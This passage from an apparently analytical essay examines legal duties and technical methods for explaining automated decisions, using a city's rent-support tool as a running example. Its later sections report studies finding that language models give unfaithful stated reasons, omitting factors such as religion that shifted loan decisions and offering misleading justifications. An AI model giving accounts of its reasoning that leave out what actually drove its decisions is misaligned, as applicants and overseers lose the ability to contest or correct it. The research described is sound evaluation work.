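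The courts reached different results mainly because the scores were used differently. In Houston, a teacher could lose her job because of a low score. In Wisconsin, the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, so the Supreme Court treated it as one consideration among several. The court added that Loomis could check the facts behind his score, because they came from public records and his own answers. A Houston teacher could not see the large body of pupils' results on which her score depended. The two courts also faced different questions, since the Houston judge had to decide only whether the claim deserved a trial.

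Neither reason in *Loomis* is very strong. A defendant who confirms that he has three convictions still can't tell whether the software counted one of them twice. A judge may also sincerely but wrongly believe that a score made no difference, given how much recommendations alone changed judges' decisions in Kentucky. Moore and colleagues call an opaque system "an accuser the defendant cannot face". The warnings are meant to make judges careful, but they contain nothing a defendant could use to challenge the score.

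The rent-support scheme is closer to Houston, because caseworkers follow the tool's recommendation 92% of the time.

### Trade secrets

Developers object that openness would let competitors copy their work. This concern is reasonable for source code but much less so for most of the city's entry, because the eligibility criteria belong to the city and a rival can't rebuild the product from a list of inputs or a count of errors.

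Moore and colleagues argue that even if the scoring method itself is the secret, a government can require transparency when it buys the system. They think secret methods may be acceptable for recommending films, but not in criminal justice. The Houston judge reasoned similarly that the remedy was to end the district's policy and let the company keep its secrets. A developer can therefore keep its method private, but it may lose public customers that need to justify their decisions.

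Staged access covers much of what remains. The public reads the entry, an auditor examines the model and test results under a confidentiality agreement, and a court can order more. China already has a form of staged access, in which companies must give the regulator a detailed security assessment, while the public gets little more than each algorithm's name, category and purpose, in downloadable Word files. This suggests that staged access can leave the public with very little information. To prevent this, the city could list everything it withholds, with the reason and the name of the auditor who has seen it.

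### Gaming by applicants

Another objection is that applicants will use published criteria to get a better result than they deserve. This is a more serious problem when an input is a proxy, something that tends to accompany what the city cares about, than when it is a real criterion. Suppose a model has learned that tenants who apply late at night are more likely to fall into arrears. Once the city publishes this, any tenant can raise her score by waiting until midnight to apply, even though her need for support hasn't changed. But if the city publishes that it accepts a landlord's letter as proof of rent, and more tenants send one, they are meeting a real requirement and the city gets better evidence.

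People can manipulate real criteria too. A tenant with an income of 1,500 a month and a rent of 590 spends 39.3% of her income on rent, just under the 40% cut-off. If her landlord agrees to raise the rent to 605, she reaches 40.3% and qualifies. The city can improve the rule without keeping it secret, either by using the rent from six months before the application or by making support increase gradually above 40%, so that crossing the line gains her little.

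Secrecy doesn't stop people from trying to game a system. Das and colleagues suggest that visa applicants who have to guess the criteria may tailor or misrepresent their information, which means more checking and longer delays for later applicants. They did not measure how often this happens. Hidden criteria also favour people who can pay an adviser with experience of past decisions.

The objection is strongest for fraud detection, where the people being examined are trying to avoid notice. The Dutch competition regulator told the Dutch government website Digital Government that it cannot disclose all its algorithms in full because this could undermine its oversight. British guidance lets public bodies withhold details that would help people game the system. The city can still publish that it checks for fraud, which records it uses and how often its suspicions prove wrong. It needs to withhold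 only the specific warning signs, which the auditor can still see.

### Information that nobody reads

Critics also doubt that anyone uses these publications. Nieuwenhuizen (2025) found in *Algorithm Registers* that neither watchdog groups nor oversight authorities currently consider the Dutch registers useful. She calls the registers a "meaningful box-ticking exercise", because filling in the entries may make public bodies more careful. The competition regulator, for example, said the national register had prompted it to update its internal list of algorithms and ask whether each was up to standard.

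A publication can also be useful even if very few people read it. Amnesty International has used Britain's register to investigate police algorithms, and one adviser who understood the income match could have helped all 900 tenants. But she would have needed an entry that mentioned the search by name, and a reason to look at it. The city can print a link to the entry in every decision letter, alongside the reasons for that tenant's decision. Before publishing the entry, it can give five advisers the draft and three invented refusals, each with a different mistake, and see how many mistakes they find.

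## Telling people about a decision and the reasons for it

An adviser can learn from a public entry that the city's tool searches tax records by name, but a tenant also needs to know which income the search found for her. Laws in Europe and the United States give people some right to an individual explanation, and the leading European case on that right concerns a phone contract.

### A contract for ten euros a month

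An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known in court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score indicating very good credit and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled this explanation inadequate. The firm gave her no further information, but Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the firm had already done enough. CK challenged that decision before Vienna's administrative court, which asked the EU's highest court what the firm had to tell her.

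In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. The GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the Court interpreted as the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data to reach the result. The Court reasoned that people can't properly use their rights to contest an automated decision and give their point of view unless they understand the reasons for it. The company must therefore explain the decision concisely and intelligibly, even if its system is complex, and show the person which of her data the software used.

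### Why a formula is not enough

The Vienna court's expert had proposed that the firm give CK the data about her, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. To let her check this, the firm would also have disclosed the scores it calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice, by contrast, ruled that a company can't meet its duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. It suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far the result would have changed if the data had been different.

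An invented model shows the difference. Suppose the city estimates each tenant's risk p of falling into arrears and approves tenants whose risk is at least 40%:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.05R − 0.3S − 2.1))

R is the percentage of her income that a tenant spends on rent, and S is her savings in months of rent. For a tenant with R = 38 and S = 2, the expression in brackets is 1.9 − 0.6 − 2.1 = −0.8, so p is 31% and the city refuses her. Few tenants could use this formula, even though it is complete and accurate. The city could instead write, "We would have approved you if you spent 46% of your income on rent, or if your savings were below two-thirds of a month's rent." If the letter also gives the figures the city used, 38% and two months, she can check them against her own papers. She can also object that a fair scheme would not penalise such modest savings.

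The statement tells her what to dispute, even though it leaves out a lot, including what would happen if her rent and savings both changed. It is also poor advice, since she would be unwise to spend her savings to qualify.

She still has to trust that the statement is true. CK had good reason to doubt it, because the score she received contradicted the refusal. The Court held that the firm had to explain any difference between that score and the profile it had sent to the phone company. It did not give CK a right to the other people's scores that the expert wanted her to have.

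### Who decides what stays secret

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy protected it from disclosing more. Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The Court rejected this general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data.

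This is a reasonable compromise, because someone independent can check the explanation even if the applicant never sees the formula. But it is slow. More than five years passed between the first Austrian court ruling in CK's favour and the judgment, in a dispute over a contract worth €120 a year. Other applicants may benefit sooner, because in March 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about people's right to information on credit scoring.

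The judgment covers only decisions that count as fully automated. The SCHUFA case showed that a score can count as such a decision if someone else relies on it heavily. The city's caseworkers follow the tool 92% of the time, so a court might or might not treat the rent-support scheme as fully automated.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a separate right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a human takes part. Under the current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person has this right when a deployer makes a decision about her based on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

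The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act include hiring, credit scoring and judging eligibility for essential public benefits, so the rent-support tool would probably qualify. Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure, and EU or national law can create other exceptions. It also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. The European consumer organisation BEUC concludes in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. This seems too pessimistic for tools like the city's, since a caseworker's involvement may take the decision outside the GDPR's right but leave it within Article 86.

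BEUC wants official guidelines that encourage deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. If a deployer refuses to explain a decision, BEUC wants it to give reasons for the refusal by a short deadline. The first proposal matters most for people like the city's tenants, because people who don't know that software assessed them have no reason to ask about it.

### Has Article 86 taken effect?

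Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and a consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave that date for Article 86. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the regulation neither amends nor postpones it. On a literal reading, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

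But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III. A deployer could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 does not apply to any of them yet. An applicant could reply that lawmakers specified exactly what they were postponing and left Article 86 out. She could add that they postponed the rules mainly because technical standards were missing and national authorities were unprepared, which has little to do with explaining a decision.

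Deployers have a better argument under the act's transitional rule, Article 111(2). If a high-risk system was already in use before the postponed date, the act applies to it only after a significant change in its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The rule covers the whole act, with no exception for Article 86. A city that installs its tool before December 2027 and does not significantly change the design could therefore claim that it owes no explanation under Article 86 until August 2030.

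Article 86 is formally in force, but applicants can't count on it yet. The delay also affects deployers' duty, in Section 3 of Chapter III, to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make decisions about them. Even if the applicant's reading is correct, she may have a right to an explanation of a tool that the AI Act doesn't yet require anyone to tell her about.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

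American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must normally notify a consumer of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. A refusal triggers this duty whether a loan officer or a neural network made the decision, which avoids the European arguments about how much human involvement is enough.

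Under Regulation B, it is too vague for a lender to tell an applicant only that she did not meet its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. The lender must give reasons that it actually considered. But the official commentary doesn't require it to explain how or why a factor counted against her. "Length of employment" can therefore be an adequate reason, even if the applicant never learns what length the lender recorded or wanted.

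The Fair Credit Reporting Act partly makes up for this when a lender relies on a credit report. The lender must then name the agency that supplied the report, disclose any credit score it used, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, applied these duties to AI in circulars in 2022 and 2023. It wrote that a lender can't use its model's complexity as an excuse for not giving specific reasons. A lender also can't tick the closest item on the government's sample form if that item isn't the real reason. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would generally be too vague. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the act and Regulation B, not the circulars.

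### Notice and access in Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required reasonable care from developers and deployers of high-risk systems. In May 2026 the state replaced that law with Senate Bill 26-189, which focuses on notices, records and individual rights. The new act covers tools that materially influence decisions in fields such as jobs, housing, lending and public benefits.

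Before using such a tool, a deployer must give people a clear notice, which can be a prominent public posting or a link close to where they apply. If the decision is unfavourable, the deployer has 30 days to send:

- a plain description of the decision and the tool's role in it;
- simple instructions for requesting the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used;
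- an explanation of the person's rights to correct her data and obtain human review.

This list does not include the reasons for the decision. A deployer could describe the tool's role accurately ("the tool recommended refusal and a caseworker agreed") without saying what the applicant lacked. The Colorado General Assembly's act lets the attorney general make rules on how deployers must describe the tool's role, so the final rules may narrow this gap.

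The act also lets a deployer withhold trade secrets if it tells the person it has done so. In the EU, a court or regulator would decide whether the secrecy was justified. The Colorado act doesn't count activities related to fraud prevention, including identity verification, as decisions. The city might therefore argue that it doesn't have to mention its search of the tax records, the step that went wrong for 1,000 tenants. The act might not even cover the city, because it defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado", although it lists public benefits among the decisions it covers.

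Under California's regulations, a business that lets software make a significant decision without human involvement must first tell people its specific purpose for using the software, what kinds of personal data affect the output, how it uses the output, and what happens if they opt out. Afterwards, a person can ask how the software processed her data and what the result was. The business must then explain enough of the logic for her to understand how the software reached its output about her, which is closer to the European right than anything in Colorado's act. But the business owes her this explanation only if she asks, and the regulations exempt some kinds of data that Colorado's act covers, including certain financial data. For this reason, Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) predicts that Colorado's rules will influence AI policy more widely.

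### Colorado's unfinished rules

The attorney general's office published draft rules on 11 August 2026. It planned to circulate a revised draft by 23 September and hold a hearing on 26 October, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The office must adopt final rules by 1 January, so deployers will have little time to adapt their letters.

The legal blog Byte Back (2026) reports that the August draft sets out what a disclosure must contain after an unfavourable decision and when a tool "materially influences" a decision. The draft also extends duties to "midstream" developers. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips told employers in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that the draft goes well beyond the act, including on what they must tell a rejected applicant. This objection is weak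 for the disclosures, because the act itself instructs the attorney general to clarify them. It may be stronger for the duties of midstream developers.

When the governor signed the law in May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted that a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI might delay it.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so a person who receives no explanation can't sue under it. Violations count as deceptive trade practices, but companies get a chance to correct them. A tenant would have to rely on the attorney general to act on her letter, whereas CK could take her own case to court.

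### The duties compared

| | Trigger | Timing | Content | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | General information when the organisation collects the data; an explanation normally within a month of a request | The procedure and principles actually applied, and which personal data the software used | A court or regulator weighs trade secrets and other people's data in each case |
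| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on the output of a high-risk system, even with human involvement | The article sets no deadline; start date open to dispute | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Critical infrastructure; exceptions in EU or national law; cases where other EU law gives the same right |
| US credit law | A refusal of credit, however the lender decided | Normally within 30 days of a completed application | The specific principal reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them | Different rules for larger business borrowers; none for complex models |
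| Colorado | A tool materially influences a decision in a listed field | A notice before use; a disclosure within 30 days of an unfavourable decision | The decision, the tool's role, the person's rights, and how to ask for more | Trade secrets; fraud prevention and security; disclosures that federal law forbids |
| California | A business makes a significant decision without human involvement | A notice before use; an answer normally within 45 days of a request | The purpose, the logic and the outcome for that person | Trade secrets; fraud prevention and security; data exempt from the state's privacy law |

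### Two refusal letters

Suppose the city refuses a tenant because the tool matched her to somebody else's tax record. The city could send her a letter like this:

> Thank you for applying for rent support. We assessed your application with the help of an automated tool that considers factors including income, rent and household circumstances. Unfortunately, your application did not reach the required level. You can find more information on our website.

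It is polite and may be entirely true, but the tenant can't tell from it that anything went wrong. The city could instead write:

> On 14 September we refused your application for rent support. We support tenants who spend more than 40% of their income on rent, and according to our records, you spend 30%. We based this on your rent, which is 640 a month according to your lease, and your income, which is 2,150 a month according to a tax record that our software found by searching for your name. With this rent, you would qualify if your income were below 1,600. A software tool (supplier and version below) read your documents and recommended refusal. A caseworker reviewed your file and made the decision. If either figure is wrong, you can call us or return the enclosed form, and we will correct it and decide again. You can also ask for a review by someone who took no part in this decision, tell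 us about anything we have missed, such as illness or violence at home, and ask for a copy of all the data we used.

The next table covers each law as if it applied to the city. In practice, US credit law would apply only if the scheme offered loans, and California's regulations would apply only if a business made the decision without a human.

| Duty | First letter | Second letter |
|---|---|---|
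| GDPR explanation | Fails: she can't tell which data the tool used or how they led to the refusal | Meets it, if these are the figures and the rule that the city actually applied |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Fails: it doesn't explain the tool's role or the main elements of the decision | Meets it |
| US credit law | Fails: not reaching "the required level" is much like not reaching a qualifying score | Gives a specific reason, but a lender would have to add the standard notice about discrimination |
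| Colorado, after the decision | Fails: it says nothing about her rights to correction and review | Meets the act's requirements, though the final rules may add more |
| California, if she asks for an explanation | Fails: it gives her no logic | Covers the purpose, logic and outcome, but a business would have to add her other privacy rights |

If the city added a few sentences to the first letter about the tool's role, the tenant's rights and how to request details, the letter could meet Colorado's requirements, but she still wouldn't know why the city refused her. A deployer that wants people to be able to find mistakes therefore has to do more than the act's text requires.

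Neither letter can satisfy the duties that apply before a decision, so the city could also print a notice at the top of its application form: "A software tool will read your documents, look up your income in the tax records and recommend a decision. A caseworker will decide." The notice should link to the register entry and explain how to ask for more information.

The second letter gives the amount and source of the income but not the employer's name. If the match is wrong, the name would reveal where a stranger works. For the same reason, staff should check that the tax record is the tenant's before they send her a copy.

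Software can fill in the second letter from the stored record, so it costs little more to send than the first. The letter is harder to automate when a caseworker refuses someone under the hardship standard, because no calculation produced the result. The caseworker then has to explain which circumstances she considered and why they fell short of serious hardship.

A tenant matched to the wrong person would be able to notice the mistake from the second letter, because it lists an income of 2,150 that she has never earned. If she received the first letter, she would need help from an adviser who happened to know that the system searches by name.

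## Checking that the reasons given match how the decision was made

A tenant who receives the city's second letter can check the income and rent in it against her own papers, but she can't tell whether those figures led to the refusal. The tool may have based the refusal on something else, such as the wording of her statement, while the software that fills in the letter inserts the official rule.

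A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the decision. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) notes that an explanation is still faithful when it correctly shows a model's bias against a group. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of unfaithful explanation: incomplete ones, which leave out a factor that influenced the decision, and unsound ones, which name a factor that didn't.

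A deployer can read the reasons for a decision directly from a simple model, compute them afterwards for a complicated one, or ask a language model to state them.

### Reading reasons off a points rule

Suppose the city uses a points rule. A tenant gets 2 points for each month of rent arrears and 3 for each child, loses 1 for each €100 of savings, and needs 10 for approval. A tenant with three months of arrears, one child and €500 scores 6 + 3 − 5 = 4, so the city refuses her.

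The city can print this sum in her letter. It explains her score completely, because nothing else went into the score, and she can redo the calculation herself. With a dozen factors, the letter would get long, and many deployers would rather name only the main reason, which is harder than it sounds, even for this rule.

### Which reason mattered most?

Feature attribution divides a score among the facts behind it, always by comparison with some reference case. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. It starts with the reference case, swaps in the applicant's facts one at a time, and records how much each swap changes the score. If a rule only adds up points, the result is just the difference in points for each fact:

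| | Her points | Average approved applicant (4 months, 2 children, €100) | Difference | Average applicant (2 months, 2 children, €500) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrears | 6 | 8 | −2 | 4 | +2 |
| Children | 3 | 6 | −3 | 6 | −3 |
| Savings | −5 | −1 | −4 | −5 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 13 | −9 | 5 | −1 |

Her savings counted most against her when she is compared with the average approved applicant, but they made no difference when she is compared with the average applicant. In that second comparison, her number of children counted most. Both attributions are correct, so the city has to disclose which comparison it used. Otherwise it could pick whichever reason is less awkward. The official commentary on US credit rules lets lenders choose their reasons by comparing an applicant either with everyone who applied or with those who only just passed.

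The second comparison also explains the refusal poorly. The average applicant scores 5 and would be refused too, so comparing the tenant with that applicant accounts for only one of the six points the tenant is short.

Attributions become harder to interpret when facts interact. Suppose the city adds 4 points for anyone with at least three months of arrears and at least two children. Starting from the average applicant, swapping in the tenant's arrears first raises the score by 6, because it triggers the bonus, and then swapping in her number of children, which is one, lowers it by 7. Swapping in the number of children first lowers the score by 3, and the arrears then raise it by 2. The Shapley method averages over all orders, which gives +4 for arrears and −5 for children. The bonus changes her attributions even though neither she nor the average applicant receives it. With twelve facts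 there are 479 million orders, so software usually uses a shortcut or averages over a sample of them.

### Counterfactuals and bad advice

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the case that would have reversed the decision. For this tenant, the city could truthfully write, "We would have approved you if you had been six months behind with your rent", since 12 + 3 − 5 = 10. Having two more children would also have reversed the decision, but neither explanation should be taken as advice.

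If the city instead told her that savings were the main reason, she might spend all €500 and apply again. She would score 9, and the city would refuse her again. The city can set its software never to suggest more arrears or more children, but then no change it could suggest would help her, and it should tell her that in its letter.

Counterfactuals also give little help to someone who thinks the decision is wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) calls them inefficient for detecting errors in data or computation. The tenant whom the tool matched to a stranger's tax record would learn little from "if your income were 550 lower" unless her letter also gave the income the tool had used.

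Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, extend this criticism to two other methods, LIME and Anchors. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Anchors looks for a few facts that almost always keep the result the same, however the others vary. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances. This odd result may well mean that the model is wrong about somebody with similar facts, but it doesn't show that the model is wrong about the applicant.

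Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that would justify reversing a decision: a wrong fact in the record, relevant evidence that the model never considered, and disagreement among equally good models. For example, if seven of ten equally good models refuse a tenant and three approve her, at least three are wrong whichever answer is right, so a randomly chosen model has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. The researchers want deployers to tell people when models disagree, show them the data used, and let them run the model on corrected facts. The city already stores most of this information, so it could offer all three at little cost.

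### When the methods disagree

Another attribution method multiplies each fact by its weight. For the points rule, this gives +6, +3 and −5, which is the same as comparing with a tenant who has no arrears, children or savings. The deployer can therefore choose among three correct answers.

In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared several popular methods for explaining complicated models and found that the methods often disagreed about which facts mattered most. The data scientists they interviewed tended to settle these disagreements with ad hoc rules of thumb. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) adds that a tiny change in a case can produce a very different explanation even when the prediction stays the same. Two people with almost identical files could then both be refused but given different reasons, so the explanations would be inconsistent even if the decisions were consistent.

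The same paper argues that people who dispute a LIME or Shapley explanation are only disputing an approximation of the model. This is too strong for the points rule, where the attribution is exact, but it is a fair objection for a large neural network. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar view of explanations computed after the decision. If this is right, these methods work best on simple models, which have the least need for them.

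### Asking a language model why

A language model can write fluent reasons for any recommendation. It produces them in the same way as its other text, so they may not match what led to the recommendation. Roy and colleagues found that models' decisions and justifications can diverge. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a simple test in which researchers change one factor in the input, see whether the decision changes, and check whether the new explanation mentions that factor.

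Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this kind of test for seven models from 2025 that judged job, loan and university applications. A language model guessed which factors might matter and wrote pairs of applications that differed in only one factor. The researchers then looked for factors that shifted decisions in one direction but that the judging model cited in at most 30% of the responses where its decision changed.

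Every model had some biases that its stated reasons rarely mentioned. In the loan task, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points in favour of minority religions. When the decision flipped, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair of applications, it called the same debt-to-income ratio too serious to overlook in one and outweighed by good credit in the other. Chance can't explain why the flips favoured minority religions, but it probably caused some of them. The model was right not to cite religion in those cases, so the 12.4% figure may understate its candour.

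Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will quit. Five other models then predicted each model's answer about a similar person, with and without seeing its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

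gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped observers more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some information about their own reasoning. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, the model chose to swerve.

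The two studies are compatible, because an explanation can describe the main factors well enough to be useful and still omit one that changes a few decisions in a hundred. If a factor shifted approvals by 3.7 percentage points among 1,000 of the city's tenants, it would change the outcome in about 37 cases, and the letters would rarely mention it.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested another kind of reason, that information was missing. Small open models answered quiz questions by choosing among several people or films, each with a short profile. They then said what was missing from the profile of one they had rejected, and Rastogi added that fact and asked again. In one of three experiments, this made the models switch to the rejected option clearly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The comparison was inconclusive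 in the other two. In an earlier pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the fact. Rent-support letters could contain the same error if they told tenants that a document was missing, but the city can check the file.

### True reasons that leave people refused

Even a true reason for a refusal may be of little use if the applicant is disqualified under several rules. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family is disqualified both because its assets are over the limit and because it owns a suitable home. A language model cited only the assets when explaining the refusal. The family could bring its assets under the limit, apply again, and be refused because of the home.

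Arunkumar V had 20 models explain refusals under seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance and student aid. An explanation passed if some change to the facts it cited would have reversed the decision. When a refusal had several reasons, explanations from leading commercial models passed 92% to 99% of the time, while those from small open models passed 23% to 70% of the time. With four or more independent reasons, the leading models' average fell to 84%. The test is lenient because an explanation can pass without telling the person which change would work.

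Language models that graded the explanations for correctness gave high marks to 84% to 89% of them, but these marks were barely related to whether an explanation passed. One strong grader identified the failures almost perfectly when asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work.

Instructing the weaker models to name every applicable rule raised each one's pass rate by 14 to 61 percentage points. Three small models did even better, with an average pass rate of 95%, when the researchers computed all the reasons from the rules and put them in the prompt. The city can do the same by having its software work out every reason from the written rule and using the language model only to turn those reasons into readable sentences.

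### Comparing the reasons for two groups

An auditor can also use attributions to compare how a model treats two groups. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in February 2026, defines a model as fair in this sense if it uses similar logic for similar people in different groups. To measure this, the researchers:

1. pick 50 people at random from one group and find the most similar person to each in the other group, then do the same in reverse, which gives 100 pairs;
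2. compute each person's attributions, normally with Shapley values;
3. test statistically whether the two groups' attributions differ.

The result is a p-value, roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the model used the same logic for both groups. The model passes if the p-value is above 0.05. On eight of nine datasets, networks trained only on facts weakly related to sex, race or another group trait had p-values above 0.9. Networks that the researchers had deliberately made unfair had p-values close to 0 on all nine. The method can also identify the facts responsible for the difference. In a dataset on incomes, it flagged sex every time, along with a family relationship field whose values include "husband" and "wife".

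A network trained in the ordinary way on the COMPAS data passed with 0.62, although its predicted reoffending rates for African-American and other defendants differed by 24 percentage points. This is possible because the measure compares only people with similar records. If the police had arrested one group more often for the same conduct, its members would have longer records, and the measure would not detect the problem.

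The measure also depends on finding similar pairs. On a German credit dataset with only 1,000 people, a model built to be fair scored 0.53, and the score rose to 0.71 when the researchers could choose pairs from the whole dataset instead of from 200 people. A bigger weakness is that a high p-value may only mean the test was too small. Unfair models became easier to detect as the number of pairs grew, so a deployer could improve its chances of passing by testing only ten pairs.

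The researchers found that three attribution methods gave nearly identical results, but they tested this on logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted facts. The methods largely coincide on such models when they share a reference, so their agreement is weak evidence about neural networks. The researchers also cite a 2020 study in which Dimanov and colleagues altered a model to lower the attribution of a sensitive trait, while the model remained unfair. An auditor who looks only at attributions could miss this, so auditors should also change the trait directly and see whether decisions change. A model that applies the same absurd logic to both groups will also pass.

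### The case for simple models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that deployers should stop trying to explain opaque models in high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can understand. An explanation that always matched an opaque model would make the model unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it matches the model 90% of the time, one person in ten may get a false explanation.

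Rudin also argues that deployers usually lose little accuracy by using a carefully built simple model when the records are made up of meaningful facts, such as income and arrears. Her best-known example is a few if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences that predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. Model multiplicity makes this plausible, because if many models are equally accurate, some of them are probably simple.

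A points rule can't read letters, scans or photographs. The city can get around much of this problem by having a language model extract the arrears, number of children and savings from a tenant's documents, then using the points rule to decide. The tenant can then check the extracted facts and the points total. This approach doesn't work for a standard such as serious hardship.

Another reply is that a simple model may be less accurate in a particular case. If the points rule were wrong about 15% of tenants and a neural network about 13%, the city would make 200 more mistakes a year with the points rule. But tenants could find and appeal some of the points rule's mistakes, and hardly any of the network's. I expect the points rule would be the better choice only if the city made appeals easy.

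Readable rules can still lack a justification. The printed sum shows a tenant that a child is worth 3 points but not why, and she may care more about the reason. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) objects to giving consumers technical explanations and argues for "justifiable" AI. It cites research in which lawyers were shown passages that software had marked as relevant, and notes that lawyers are used to working with facts, arguments and evidence rather than marked passages. But someone can write a good justification for a decision the tool reached for a bad reason. If the scheme's criteria are published, a caseworker can at least check whether the rule supports the refusal. The city still needs reasons that match how the tool decided, because even a justified refusal can result from a fault that will harm the next tenant.

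### Testing the city's letters

If a language model applies the policy, the city can test the model's stated reasons on 200 refused files. The city changes the facts named in each refusal letter to values that should qualify, then reruns the files. Suppose the model now recommends approving 170. In the other 30, the letter either left out another reason or named one that had no effect, and caseworkers can read those files to find out which.

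To look for hidden factors, the city then restores the original files and changes a detail that no letter mentions, such as the tenant's first name. Based on the earlier repeat test, it would expect about seven of the 200 recommendations to change by chance. If 20 change, the name or something associated with it is probably affecting the results. The city should repeat the test with other details, including religion and writing style, and take into account that if it runs many tests, one may show many changes by chance.

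Tenants can't do this checking for the city, and their approval is a poor substitute for it. In *On the Interplay of Transparency and Fairness in AI-Informed Decision-Making*, Schöffer (2023) reports an online study in which people thought better of a system when they received more information about it. Schöffer warns that a designer could exploit this to win trust for a problematic system.

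## Testing whether people find the procedure fair

The city needs to know what tenants think of its procedure, even though their approval can't show that the city's reasons are true. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, cite research linking fair treatment by an authority to people's willingness to obey the law and cooperate. Tenants who think the scheme is rigged may also never apply.

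### What the questionnaires ask

Researchers usually measure perceived fairness by having people answer questions or rate statements on a five- or seven-point scale. Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe a survey in which bank employees answered the question, "How fair were the procedures used to determine pay increases?" A separate question, about how fairly the bank rewarded their effort, measured distributive fairness.

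Longer questionnaires have separate items for different parts of a procedure. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) used seven items on procedure from Colquitt's scale and four on informational fairness from Schöffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022). The table contains statements on these topics for the city's tenants, with invented wording.

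| Topic | Statement for the tenant to rate | What the city can check for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | I could tell the city about my situation. | Whether the form has room for facts it doesn't ask about |
| Influence | What I said could have changed the decision. | Whether changing tenants' statements changes any recommendations |
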